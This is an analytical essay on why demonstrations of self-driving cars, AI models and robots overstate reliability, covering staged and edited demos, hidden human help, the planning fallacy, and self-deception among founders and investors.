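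Suppose a company's self-driving car always fails at one in 50 of a city's junctions. A route with 20 junctions has a two-in-three chance of including none of these. If the company drives a route without any of them 100 times, the car passes 2,000 junctions without failing, and the rule of three seems to exclude any failure rate above one in 667. But the true rate across the city is one in 50. The company has tested only 20 different junctions, and has learned very little from the other 1,980 passes.

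A successful demonstration is even weaker evidence if the team repeated the route until a run succeeded. A self-driving car that completes a difficult route only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts, and a 96% chance in 30. A team that keeps trying will almost certainly get a clean run whether the car is good or bad, so the run is hardly any evidence of its reliability. A viewer would learn much more from the number of failed attempts. One success in ten suggests a success rate of very roughly 10%, while ten in ten would be encouraging.

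In 2009, Google's founders set their engineers ten 100-mile routes, 1,000 miles in total. The engineers worked on them for more than a year, so the finished runs don't establish even the weak bound of at most one failure per 333 miles.

### How errors compound

Demonstrations also tend to be short, and an unreliable system can often complete a short task. When every step has to go right, a longer task gives the system more chances to fail. If it has a 95% chance of success at each step, it has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of finishing a 20-step task.

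| Success per step | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

An audience watching a three-step task would have trouble telling these systems apart, because even the worst succeeds six times out of seven. On a 100-step task, the best system nearly always finishes, while the worst almost never does.

The table assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from them, so real systems can do better. A system that corrects half its mistakes raises its success rate from 95% to 97.5% on each step, and from 36% to 60% over 20 steps. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult jobs. If a system fails at every step in 5% of jobs and makes no errors in the rest, its average success rate is 95% per step and also 95% per job. The calculation shows why it's risky to judge long tasks by short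 ones, but it predicts poorly how a particular system will do.

### The march of nines

Karpathy describes the work that follows a demonstration as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. In his experience, each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

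If each additional nine of reliability takes two years and a service needs five nines (one failure in 100,000 attempts), a system that works 90% of the time needs eight more years of work. It might already look nearly finished, because someone who tries it once will probably see it succeed. Later improvements are also harder to notice. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every 100 attempts, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in every 10,000.

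This is one engineer's rule of thumb, and Karpathy said he didn't know exactly how many nines his team had achieved. But there is good reason to expect something like it, because the remaining failures come from increasingly rare situations. To collect 100 examples of a problem, a company has to drive 100,000 miles if the problem occurs every 1,000 miles, and 100 million if it occurs every million miles. Each nine should therefore take ten times as much driving as the last, which makes Karpathy's rule fairly optimistic. It could hold if developers keep enlarging their fleets or find good substitutes for driving, such as simulation.

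A person who drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo's fleet covers more than six times that distance in a week, so every week it should meet several situations that a driver would meet once in a lifetime. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says in The Michigan Engineer's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* that every breakthrough also "revealed a new layer of complexity". He thinks the main obstacle to a car that can drive anywhere is becoming confident that it can handle any situation.

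How many nines of reliability a product needs depends on how serious its failures are. A program that suggests essay titles can be useful even if half its suggestions are bad, because the writer can ignore those. Karpathy limits his argument to products whose failures are serious, where he thinks the gap between demonstration and product is largest.

### Is driver assistance a false summit?

To develop driverless cars, Tesla has sold a system that drives under the owner's supervision, aiming to improve it until it no longer needs supervision. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this approach "a false summit". Waymo argues that a system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the driving, because supervised driving and simulation can "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations.

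If the supervising driver in a self-driving car sees a cyclist wobble and brakes a moment early, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked on its own. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator, but the simulated cyclist may behave more predictably than the real one did. The record shows the same smooth drive with one cautious intervention whether the software would have stopped safely or hit the cyclist.

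Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* reads it as an attack on Tesla, although Waymo's post never names the company. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also favour Waymo because of its head start. It concludes that Waymo's experience gives the argument weight but doesn't settle the debate.

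It seems right that good supervised driving is weak evidence of how a car will do alone, but Waymo's history doesn't support a stronger claim. Its cars drove with safety drivers for years before the company removed them, so supervised driving was a useful stage for Waymo too. The rapid growth of Tesla's driverless mileage in Austin also counts against the idea that Tesla's approach leads nowhere, though mileage doesn't show whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's.

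### Selecting the best run

In October 2016 Tesla published a video of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. Its opening text said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk promoted it on Twitter, writing "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

Ashok Elluswamy, who worked on Tesla's self-driving promotional video and later became director of its Autopilot software, testified under oath in 2022 about how the company made the video. He was testifying in a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (Jin, 2023) reports his testimony that the team had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had taken control during test runs, and that a car had crashed into a fence while trying to park itself.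 *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies* adds that the team needed several takes to get a run without human intervention.

Elluswamy said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy. Musk had said something similar in private. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) cites internal emails showing that he oversaw the video and dictated its opening text. In one email, which Gizmodo quotes, he told the team it was "fine to hardcode some of it", meaning they could program behaviour just for this drive, because Tesla would later replace it with production software. He added that he would tell the world what the car would be able to do, not what it could do on delivery.

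The defence would be reasonable if viewers had known about it, but the text and the tweet were both in the present tense, and neither mentioned the mapping or the failed runs. The film may well show a real drive without intervention, but viewers could not know how many other drives had gone differently.

### Editing

In December 2023 Google released a video of its AI model Gemini apparently talking with a person in real time about what it saw. Gemini recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors and followed a ball hidden under moving cups. Google said in the video's description that it had sped up the responses. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google later confirmed that staff had given Gemini still images and typed prompts, not video and speech.

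The typed prompts sometimes contained help that viewers didn't see. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), Google's account of the method, published on the same day as the video, shows that the prompt for rock, paper, scissors included the words "Hint: it's a game." For the cups, staff told Gemini where the ball started and showed it images representing each swap. The video differed most from the actual prompt in a game with a world map. The BBC found that the prompt had laid out the rules and given examples of right and wrong answers, although in the video Gemini seemed to invent the game when asked for an idea.

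Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told Fortune (2023) that the Gemini video was "completely real", with real prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts of it. Gemini did produce the answers, but her defence doesn't fit the map game. The video appeared to show Gemini inventing the game, when it was playing by rules a person had given it, which takes a different ability from inventing one. A person had also picked out the frames, so Gemini didn't have to notice which moments in a continuous scene mattered.

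### Human help

In remote assistance, human staff advise or direct a system from a distance when it can't proceed alone. Passengers in a driverless car can't see this help, so the empty driver's seat may make the car seem more independent than it is.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that staff at Cruise, GM's former robotaxi company, were intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The two figures are compatible. A car averaging 10 miles an hour takes 24 minutes to drive four miles, so 43 seconds of help over that distance would mean it was assisted about 3% of the time. Neither figure shows how often the cars would have gone wrong without help, since staff sometimes only confirmed what a car was already planning to do.

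Waymo's cars sent requests for this kind of confirmation during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo explained, in a statement Brooks reproduces, that the cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but may occasionally send a request for a person to check. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the sudden rise in requests created a backlog. Waiting cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

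The power cut revealed a dependence on staff that Waymo's record on normal days didn't show, because the cars don't usually all get stuck at once. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, 17 people can just about handle them. If a power cut makes every car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200. To prevent a repeat, Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. Brooks interprets this as removing a safety check because there weren't enough people to support it. It could also be a reasonable change if the confirmations were rarely necessary, as the 7,000 successful crossings suggest.

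Similar disputes arise outside driving. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, customers take goods and leave without stopping at a till, and cameras and sensors work out what they owe. The Information reported in April 2024 that about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022 had needed human review, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system. Amazon rejected this description, saying that staff didn't watch shoppers live to produce receipts, mostly labelled video to improve the software, and checked only a small minority of visits. Shoppers would have the same experience under either account, so they can't tell from it which is right.

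Makers of humanoid robots often rely on teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements. At a Tesla event in October 2024, the company's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but according to press reports, employees controlled much of this remotely. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid companies release videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that every such demonstration in person is teleoperated. That is a sweeping claim, and Brooks used to sell a competing kind of robot. When a robot is teleoperated, though, the demonstration shows what its motors and hands can do, but the operator supplies the intelligence.

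### How makers mislead themselves

The people who demonstrate a system know about the failed runs, unlike the audience, but they can still overestimate its reliability for other reasons.

Developers can become overconfident by fixing the problems they find while preparing a demonstration. Suppose a self-driving car fails at 1,000 places in a city, and ten of them are on the demonstration route. The engineers fix those ten problems, and after a few weeks the car drives the route perfectly. The other 990 problems remain, and if the repairs were specific to the route, the car is barely better anywhere else. The engineers may still conclude that it has become good at driving, because they have seen it go from failing constantly to not failing at all, and they can explain how they fixed each failure.

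Musk made a related mistake in his 2016 email when he treated the hard-coded parts as gaps that programmers would later fill in with production software. But when engineers have mapped and rehearsed a route, the parts they still have to hard-code are likely to be the ones the general software can't yet handle, and writing software that can handle them may be most of the project.

Supervised testing also lets developers judge their own systems generously. Kalra and Paddock describe how, after a safety driver takes over, engineers work out what the car would have done otherwise, so the people who built the car judge whether it would have crashed. An engineer who wants the car to be ready can decide that it would have stopped in time, which would be a case of the motivated misinterpretation that Mele described. Waymo acknowledges a version of this risk in its own software. It uses a separate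 AI system, the Critic, to look for bad driving, and says that without it the driving system risks "grading its own homework". The Critic provides some protection, but it doesn't make the assessment independent of Waymo, which built both systems.

A successful demonstration can mislead developers even without an audience. We know of no failed takes or hidden operators behind Karpathy's ride, but it still misled him because one good drive felt like more evidence than it was.

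### What a demonstration does establish

A genuine demonstration shows that a task is possible, which can be important news. After DARPA's first desert race, sceptics could reasonably doubt that any driverless vehicle could finish such a course, until vehicles did so in the second race.

If a system succeeds on its only attempt at a randomly chosen task, we can rule out only success rates below 5%, with 95% confidence. Ten successes in a row would rule out rates below 74%. If the developers chose the best of an unknown number of runs, we learn only that the success rate is above zero.

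A failed demonstration can be much more informative than a successful one. Suppose a company claims that its car fails once in 10,000 trips. If that is true, ten randomly chosen trips have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. One failure in ten would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, while ten successes would barely support it.

A successful demonstration shows only that the system could do the task under the conditions of the demonstration, including any help it got. Tesla's video showed that a car could drive a route its engineers had mapped beforehand. Google's video showed that a model could answer questions about selected still images when a person gave it hints.

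A demonstration that something is possible is also a poor guide to when it will be available. Google and OpenAI both released systems that could talk about live video in December 2024, a year after the Gemini video had appeared to show one. Tesla first carried passengers without a safety monitor in the car in January 2026, more than nine years after its video.

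## Do developers and investors believe their own claims?

Tesla's executives could have believed their promises about self-driving cars, even though the company's engineers knew about the failed runs during the making of its 2016 video. One theory is that people are especially likely to fool themselves when they need to persuade others, as founders do when raising money.

### Self-deception as a means of persuasion

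In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that if animals often deceive each other, natural selection should make them good at spotting deception, and should then make deceivers partly unaware of their own deception so that they don't give themselves away. Von Hippel and Trivers developed this into a general theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and hide any sign of lying. Someone who believes a false claim avoids both difficulties, and may face less punishment if others discover it was false. Overrating oneself also makes a person look more confident, which brings social advantages.

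If the theory is right, a founder who tells investors that her robot will be ready next year will raise more money if she believes it. She will also be in less trouble if the robot is late than if she had lied.

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, one of the objections the journal published beside the theory, Pinker (2011) thought the theory worked when there was an audience to deceive, but that psychologists often applied it to optimism and self-motivation, where there is none. He imagined a venture with a 35% chance of success that is a good bet because the payoff is large. A mind would do better to accept any venture with more than a 30% chance and see the 35% accurately than to refuse anything below 50% and delude itself into seeing 70%. The false belief can spoil every other decision that depends on it, such as whether a founder should mortgage her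 house.

If this argument is right, founders don't need false beliefs to be brave, and their self-deception should mainly involve claims they need to convince other people of.

Pinker uses "self-deception" more strictly than Mele does. For Pinker, self-deceivers must have an accurate picture of the facts somewhere in their minds as well as an inflated one. A founder who has only the inflated picture is therefore biased but not self-deceived, whereas on Mele's account she could be both.

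The psychologist Aldert Vrij objected, in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and that research shows people are poor at detecting lies. If investors seldom notice when a founder is lying, she has little need to believe her own claims in order to deceive them. This weakens the evolutionary argument that self-deception helps people deceive others, but sincere confidence could still make a founder more persuasive in other ways, such as by making her work harder on the pitch.

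In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) pointed to a gap between what self-deceivers say and what they truly believe, and suggested that people affirm some things as a signal to themselves. An executive who repeats that a product is nearly ready may therefore be trying to convince himself, and may not fully believe it.

### Does having to persuade others raise confidence?

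Schwardmann and van der Weele tested the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test, divided them into groups of four, and asked each person to estimate their chance of being in the top two of their group. Before answering, half learned that they could later earn €15 by persuading "employers", played by other participants, that they had done well. The answers were private, and the payment scheme rewarded people for stating what they believed.

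Exactly half of the participants had to be in the top two, so accurate answers would have averaged about 50%. Those who didn't know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and those who did averaged 62.0%. Expecting to have to persuade someone apparently made people more confident about a test they had already taken.

The difference was only just statistically significant, and removing one unusually modest participant made it non-significant. A replication with 400 people gave stronger results, 60.8% against 54.4%.

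The researchers also tested whether confidence improved candidates' ratings from employers. Before the interviews, each candidate saw a coloured ball that gave a hint about the result. The hint was right three times out of four, so some candidates became more or less confident by luck. A candidate whose confidence rose by ten percentage points for this reason got ratings about three points higher. In sessions where employers first had a short lesson in spotting lies, confidence had no measurable benefit. But a fault in the randomisation made those results hard to interpret, so they don't show that a little training protects investors.

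Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for information about their performance, they did so in ways that favoured good news, which is Mele's selective evidence-gathering. The extra confidence again made them more persuasive. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a similar experiment, co-authored by von Hippel, in which people were paid to present a man called Mark as good or bad. They processed the information about him in a biased way and convinced themselves before they convinced others.

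Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 experienced debaters at four international competitions. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely relevant facts were to be true, and how likely their side of the motion was to win in the other rooms. Asking about the other rooms measured their belief in the case rather than in their own skill.

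After 15 minutes, the two sides of the debate already disagreed by about 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on who would win. Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour didn't remove these gaps, and raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 didn't reliably reduce them. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less, but they were just as overconfident about their side. Before the debate, however, debaters didn't give clearly more money to a charity that fitted their side.

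Part of the cause was that debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and did not seem to correct for this. An AI company's staff could make the same mistake even if they had no wish to believe the company's claims. Someone who has spent a year preparing answers to investors' doubts will easily think of reasons why the product will work.

These experiments are good evidence that persuaders can come to believe what they say, because participants stood to lose money by exaggerating in their private answers. But the effects are small. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that theirs is about 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies, and a shift of 4 to 7 points would raise someone's estimate of the chance of launching on time from 30% to about 35%. The beliefs of a founder who makes the same case for ten years might shift much more, but the experiments were too short to show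 this. They also don't show that anyone kept an accurate belief hidden from themselves, so they support Mele's kind of self-deception better than Pinker's.

The results also apply to investors, who often have to recommend what they own. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche that Schwardmann and colleagues cite, participants played financial advisers. Those who earned a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves.

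### How founders rate their chances

In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners. While 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, only 39% said the same of businesses like theirs. 33% put their own chance at ten in ten. Those poorly prepared to run a business were about as optimistic as the rest.

A third of the owners said their business had no chance of failing, in a country where about half of new businesses close within five years. Some may have been trying to sound committed, since they weren't paid for accuracy. They had also started their firms already, so they had reason to feel better about a decision they couldn't easily reverse.

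The owners' belief that they would do better than similar firms is harder to explain. Starting a business is hard, and Moore and Healy's theory predicts that people expect to do worse than others at hard tasks.

A market-entry experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), suggests an answer. Players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Five excess entrants therefore lost as much as the winners gained, and with six or more, the entrants lost money as a group.

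More people entered the game in rounds where quiz skill decided the ranking than in rounds where chance did. Most entrants expected to make a profit themselves, even though they expected the entrants as a whole to lose money. The difference in entry between skill and chance rounds was largest when players had volunteered knowing that the game would reward skill. They seem to have overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

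An engineer who leaves a large company to build self-driving cars may overestimate her chances because she compares herself with the wrong group. She is right that she is better than most engineers, but she will be competing with other people who left because they were too. She can make this mistake without any motive to deceive herself.

### How markets select optimists

Investors can be unbiased on average and still pay too much. Suppose ten of them independently estimate a company's value, with normally distributed errors that average zero. The highest estimate will, on average, be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. If the company is worth $10 billion and the standard deviation is $3 billion, the most optimistic investor will on average think it's worth about $14.6 billion. If the company sells its shares to whoever offers the most, that investor sets the price.

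More competition makes the problem worse. With 100 investors, the highest estimate is expected to be 2.5 standard deviations too high, or $17.5 billion. A careful investor can correct for this by bidding below her own estimate, since she will win mostly when she has overestimated. Economists call the failure to do so the winner's curse. In an open auction, the price also stops rising when the second most optimistic bidder drops out. With ten bidders, that happens at about one standard deviation above the true value.

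Sceptics can push down a public company's share price by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They can rarely short a private company. Investors who think a private AI laboratory is worth half its valuation don't invest, and their opinion doesn't affect the price.

If ten equally able engineers estimate the chance that a driverless taxi company could succeed, the one who starts such a company is likely to be the one with the highest estimate. The founder may then seem to be deceiving herself when she has only made an honest overestimate.

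If selection explains founders' optimism, they were already optimistic before they had anything to sell, whereas self-persuasion would have made them more optimistic afterwards. The debating study could separate the two explanations because the organisers assigned sides at random. Nobody assigns people at random to run AI companies, so the next best evidence would be forecasts recorded before and after people joined one.

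### What investors say about AGI

As with Waymo, a high valuation of an AI company doesn't show that its investors believe the boldest claims. In March 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI that valued the company at $300 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI would be worth $3 trillion if it built AGI and $100 billion if it didn't. The price is fair when

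p × 3,000 + (1 − p) × 100 = 300

where p is the chance of success and the amounts are in billions. This gives p = 200/2,900, or about 7%. (The calculation ignores the years of waiting, which would raise the figure.)

In June 2024, SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive by 2035. SoftBank would benefit if people believed him, because it owns AI companies and has to borrow to buy more. But Son is also SoftBank's largest shareholder, and in October 2025 the group sold its entire stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.8 billion, partly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. This suggests that he sincerely expects AI to be extremely valuable, though it doesn't show that he believes the 2035 date. He has sincerely misjudged an investment before, putting billions into the office-rental company WeWork, which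 collapsed in value. He later called the investment foolish.

By January 2026 some investors were claiming that AGI had arrived. In *2026: This is AGI*, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and argued that AI agents that work on their own for long periods already had it in practice. Sequoia owned part of OpenAI and looked for start-ups building such agents, so it gained if founders and other investors shared its excitement. Venture capitalists also usually keep about a fifth of the profits on their clients' money without bearing a fifth of the losses, so they lose less than their clients when they are too optimistic.

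But the partners may well have believed what they wrote. They acknowledged that agents still failed, and current agents can figure many things out. Calling this ability AGI was the exaggeration, because most readers would take the term to mean general competence.

Companies don't always make the claims that would benefit them financially. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early, but it didn't. It may have been honest, or it may have expected Microsoft to sue. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement.

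### Did Musk believe his dates?

Musk's missed deadlines for self-driving cars are the best case for comparing public claims with private ones, because lawsuits and records requests have revealed some of what Tesla said privately.

In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than people that year. On 9 March, Tesla staff spoke to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars. According to the DMV's memo of the call, which the legal transparency group PlainSite obtained and published, Tesla engineer CJ Moore said that one of Musk's tweets did not match "engineering reality". Tesla was still at level 2 (supervised driving). Its staff said they couldn't tell whether the rates of improvement Musk was extrapolating from would be enough by the end of the year.

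According to the memo, Tesla thought it would need to reach one or two million miles per driver intervention before moving to higher levels of automation. If its cars then needed help every ten miles, which is only a guess, reaching a million miles would take a 100,000-fold improvement, or nearly 17 doublings. To manage that by December, the distance between interventions would have to double about every two and a half weeks. Even starting from 1,000 miles, it would have to double about every month. An extrapolation that reached level 5 in 2021 was therefore very optimistic.

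Tesla had been even more cautious in November 2020, when it told the DMV in a letter that it expected the final version of its city-driving feature to remain at level 2.

In these records, Tesla gave the regulator a gloomier account than Musk gave investors, so he may have deliberately exaggerated to investors. But Tesla also had a reason to sound modest to the DMV. California requires companies that test cars at level 3 or above to get a permit and report their crashes and interventions, and it exempts level 2 cars. The letter and the call may therefore have understated what Tesla expected.

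The memo also shows that people at Tesla who knew the software disagreed with Musk's dates, but it reveals less about what he believed. If they had told him they disagreed, he could have concluded that they lacked ambition. He had some experience to support this, since engineers had doubted his plans for rockets that later worked. Dismissing their doubts this way would be self-deception if he did it because he wanted the dates to be right.

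In a class action by Tesla owners, the company's lawyers argued in November 2022 that "mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud". This is a poor description of what Musk said, even though the general principle is surely correct, because "highly confident" and "this year" are not the language of a long-term aspiration. Either he privately regarded full self-driving as a distant goal and was exaggerating, or he was as confident as he sounded and the lawyers' description was wrong. Their argument is weak evidence of what their client believed, because lawyers choose the argument most likely to win.

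Two lawsuits by Tesla's investors failed on appeal, but its customers have had more success. Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the main claims in their case in May 2024, and in August 2025 she allowed certain California buyers to sue as a group. They allege that Tesla's cars lacked the hardware for the full self-driving it had promised since 2016. Neither of her rulings decided whether Tesla had deceived anyone.

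In December 2025 California's DMV adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver assistance misleadingly, particularly through the name "Autopilot". In February 2026 the DMV dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence after the company changed its marketing in the state.

These cases can come out differently partly because the legal standards differ. Investors who sue over a forecast generally have to prove that the speaker knew it was false. California's rules on car advertising also cover sellers who should have known their claims were false. An executive who has fooled himself is therefore safer from investor lawsuits than one who knows the truth, which is the reduced punishment that von Hippel and Trivers described.

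There is also evidence that Musk was sincere. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes a meeting in August 2022 at which Tesla's designers wanted the robotaxi to have a steering wheel and pedals in case the software wasn't ready. Musk overruled them and said he would take the blame if it failed. This would have been an expensive decision if he didn't believe his own forecast, although he knew that a biographer was in the room. In 2019 Tesla also stopped letting customers buy their leased Model 3s, because it wanted the cars for its robotaxi fleet. It allowed these purchases again in late 2024.

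Musk's trades in Tesla shares are mixed evidence of whether he believes his own claims. In September 2025 he bought about $1 billion of them, adding less than 1% to his stake. From late 2021 to the end of 2022 he had sold nearly $40 billion, some of it in the same year he was "highly confident" of full self-driving. Someone certain of that should have expected the price to soar and kept the shares if he could. But Musk had a very large tax bill and then bought Twitter, so the sales don't necessarily mean he had doubts.

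Musk eventually accepted some contrary evidence. In January 2025 he admitted that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving. He seems to have honestly revised his view, since the replacements will cost Tesla money, but his admission came years after the company told buyers that their cars had all the hardware they needed.

Musk seems to have expected driverless Teslas and built products around that expectation, but he also exaggerated how far the software had already come, as in the 2016 video. It is unclear how likely he thought each date was. If he gave full self-driving in 2021 a 90% chance, he was badly overconfident, whereas if he gave it 20%, he misled his investors. His actions are consistent with either number, since a 20% chance could be enough to justify designing a robotaxi.

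Only a private forecast from the time could show whether he believed his public claims, and even that might not show how he arrived at the forecast. His private confidence may have risen to match those claims after he spent years telling investors that the cars were nearly ready.

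## How do organisations come to share an inflated picture of their systems?

Most people who build an AI system never have to pitch it to investors, but they often share their leaders' optimism. This can happen without anyone lying if colleagues all make the same ordinary mistake about how long work takes and their company then loses the information that would have corrected them.

### The planning fallacy

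People commit the planning fallacy even when they know that most projects like theirs have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. Each gave a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and a date if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

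| | Average days from the survey | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| If everything went badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. On average, the worst-case dates were only a week too early, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But about half of the students overran their worst-case dates, which should happen rarely. Students who expected to take longer generally did, so a supervisor could still have used the forecasts to guess who would finish first, though not to guess when anyone would finish.

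The students might have given early dates to impress the researchers. To test this, Buehler and colleagues ran a second study in which they told some participants that the researchers would check their forecasts for accuracy. These participants were just as optimistic as the others. On average, participants were 74% sure of finishing an academic project by the date they gave, but they finished only 37% of the projects by then.

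Buehler and colleagues attribute overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of one's own project instead of from the results of similar past projects (the outside view). When students thought aloud while making a forecast, 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about past problems. A plan lists the steps to success, so a more detailed plan makes success easier to imagine but doesn't make delays less likely.

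Students also attributed their earlier delays to causes that were external, temporary and specific to one project. An engineer who blames last year's delay on a late sensor delivery sees little reason to expect another delay this year, even if something different goes wrong every year.

None of this requires a wish to deceive anyone. But Buehler and colleagues suspect that people dismiss their own history most readily when they dislike what it implies. In those cases, the planning fallacy would also be self-deception in Mele's sense.

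Professionals also underestimate how long their work will take. In a 1970 study cited by Buehler and colleagues, engineers consistently underestimated the time needed to overhaul equipment at power stations. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work tasks. Discussing a forecast with colleagues may not help. Jarrett (2005), in *Is your time always running out?*, describes two studies of hundreds of business students in which Buehler's team found that groups were even more unrealistic than individuals.

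### Who joins and who stays

People choose an employer partly by how likely they think it is to succeed. Suppose a company promises to build a machine with general competence, and 200 of 1,000 qualified engineers expect such a machine within ten years. If half of these believers and a tenth of the 800 doubters apply, the company has 100 believers and 80 doubters to choose from. Suppose it hires them all, and each year 10% of the remaining believers and 30% of the remaining doubters leave. After three years, about 73 believers and 27 doubters are left. Without anyone changing their mind, believers make up 73% of the company, compared with 20% of the profession.

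When nearly three-quarters of a new employee's expert colleagues agree, this mostly reflects who applied and who stayed, but she may take it as strong evidence that they are right.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. Some doubters do take such jobs, as Paul Christiano's sceptical contacts in the self-driving industry did. The people who leave aren't always doubters, either. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI before he published *AI 2027*.

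### Uber's fleet forecasts

Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over the alleged theft of trade secrets, and the case made some of Uber's internal forecasts public.

Around May 2016 Uber projected that it would have 13,000 autonomous vehicles by 2019. Four months later it raised the figure to more than 75,000, according to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019). Uber also expected to need no safety drivers by 2020. CarsGuide also gives 2019 as the date for the 75,000 vehicles and adds that Uber expected its driverless cars to be profitable by 2018. FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* dates the larger fleet to 2022, in which case the revision was less drastic.

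Both dates were far too early. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 without having launched a driverless service.

In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised an internal slide that estimated what buying Otto would be worth to Uber if it saved one or two years of development. The "baseline" scenario had Uber's service in 13 cities by 2022 and the "optimistic" one had it in 30, which gave values between $836 million and $2.61 billion. His summary mentions no pessimistic scenario like the one Buehler's students had to imagine.

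It is unclear how seriously Uber took this slide. *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic* (2017) argued that Uber had never used the analysis and that events had disproven its assumptions within 18 months. Uber was paying Bratic, and lower expected profits would have meant lower damages, so he had reason to play the slide down. The judge still planned to let Waymo "try to hold Uber to those sky-high numbers".

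The fleet forecasts are better evidence of what Uber's managers believed, because they appeared in private presentations as well as public ones. If the company had been exaggerating deliberately, its private numbers would probably have been less optimistic. But presenters may also want to impress a private audience, such as a board that has to approve the budget.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

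The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could no longer prevent the collision. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

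Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, but its trainers taught the human operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The reason for this mismatch isn't documented. The software developers may not have known what the operators saw, or they may have known and relied on the operators to deal with it.

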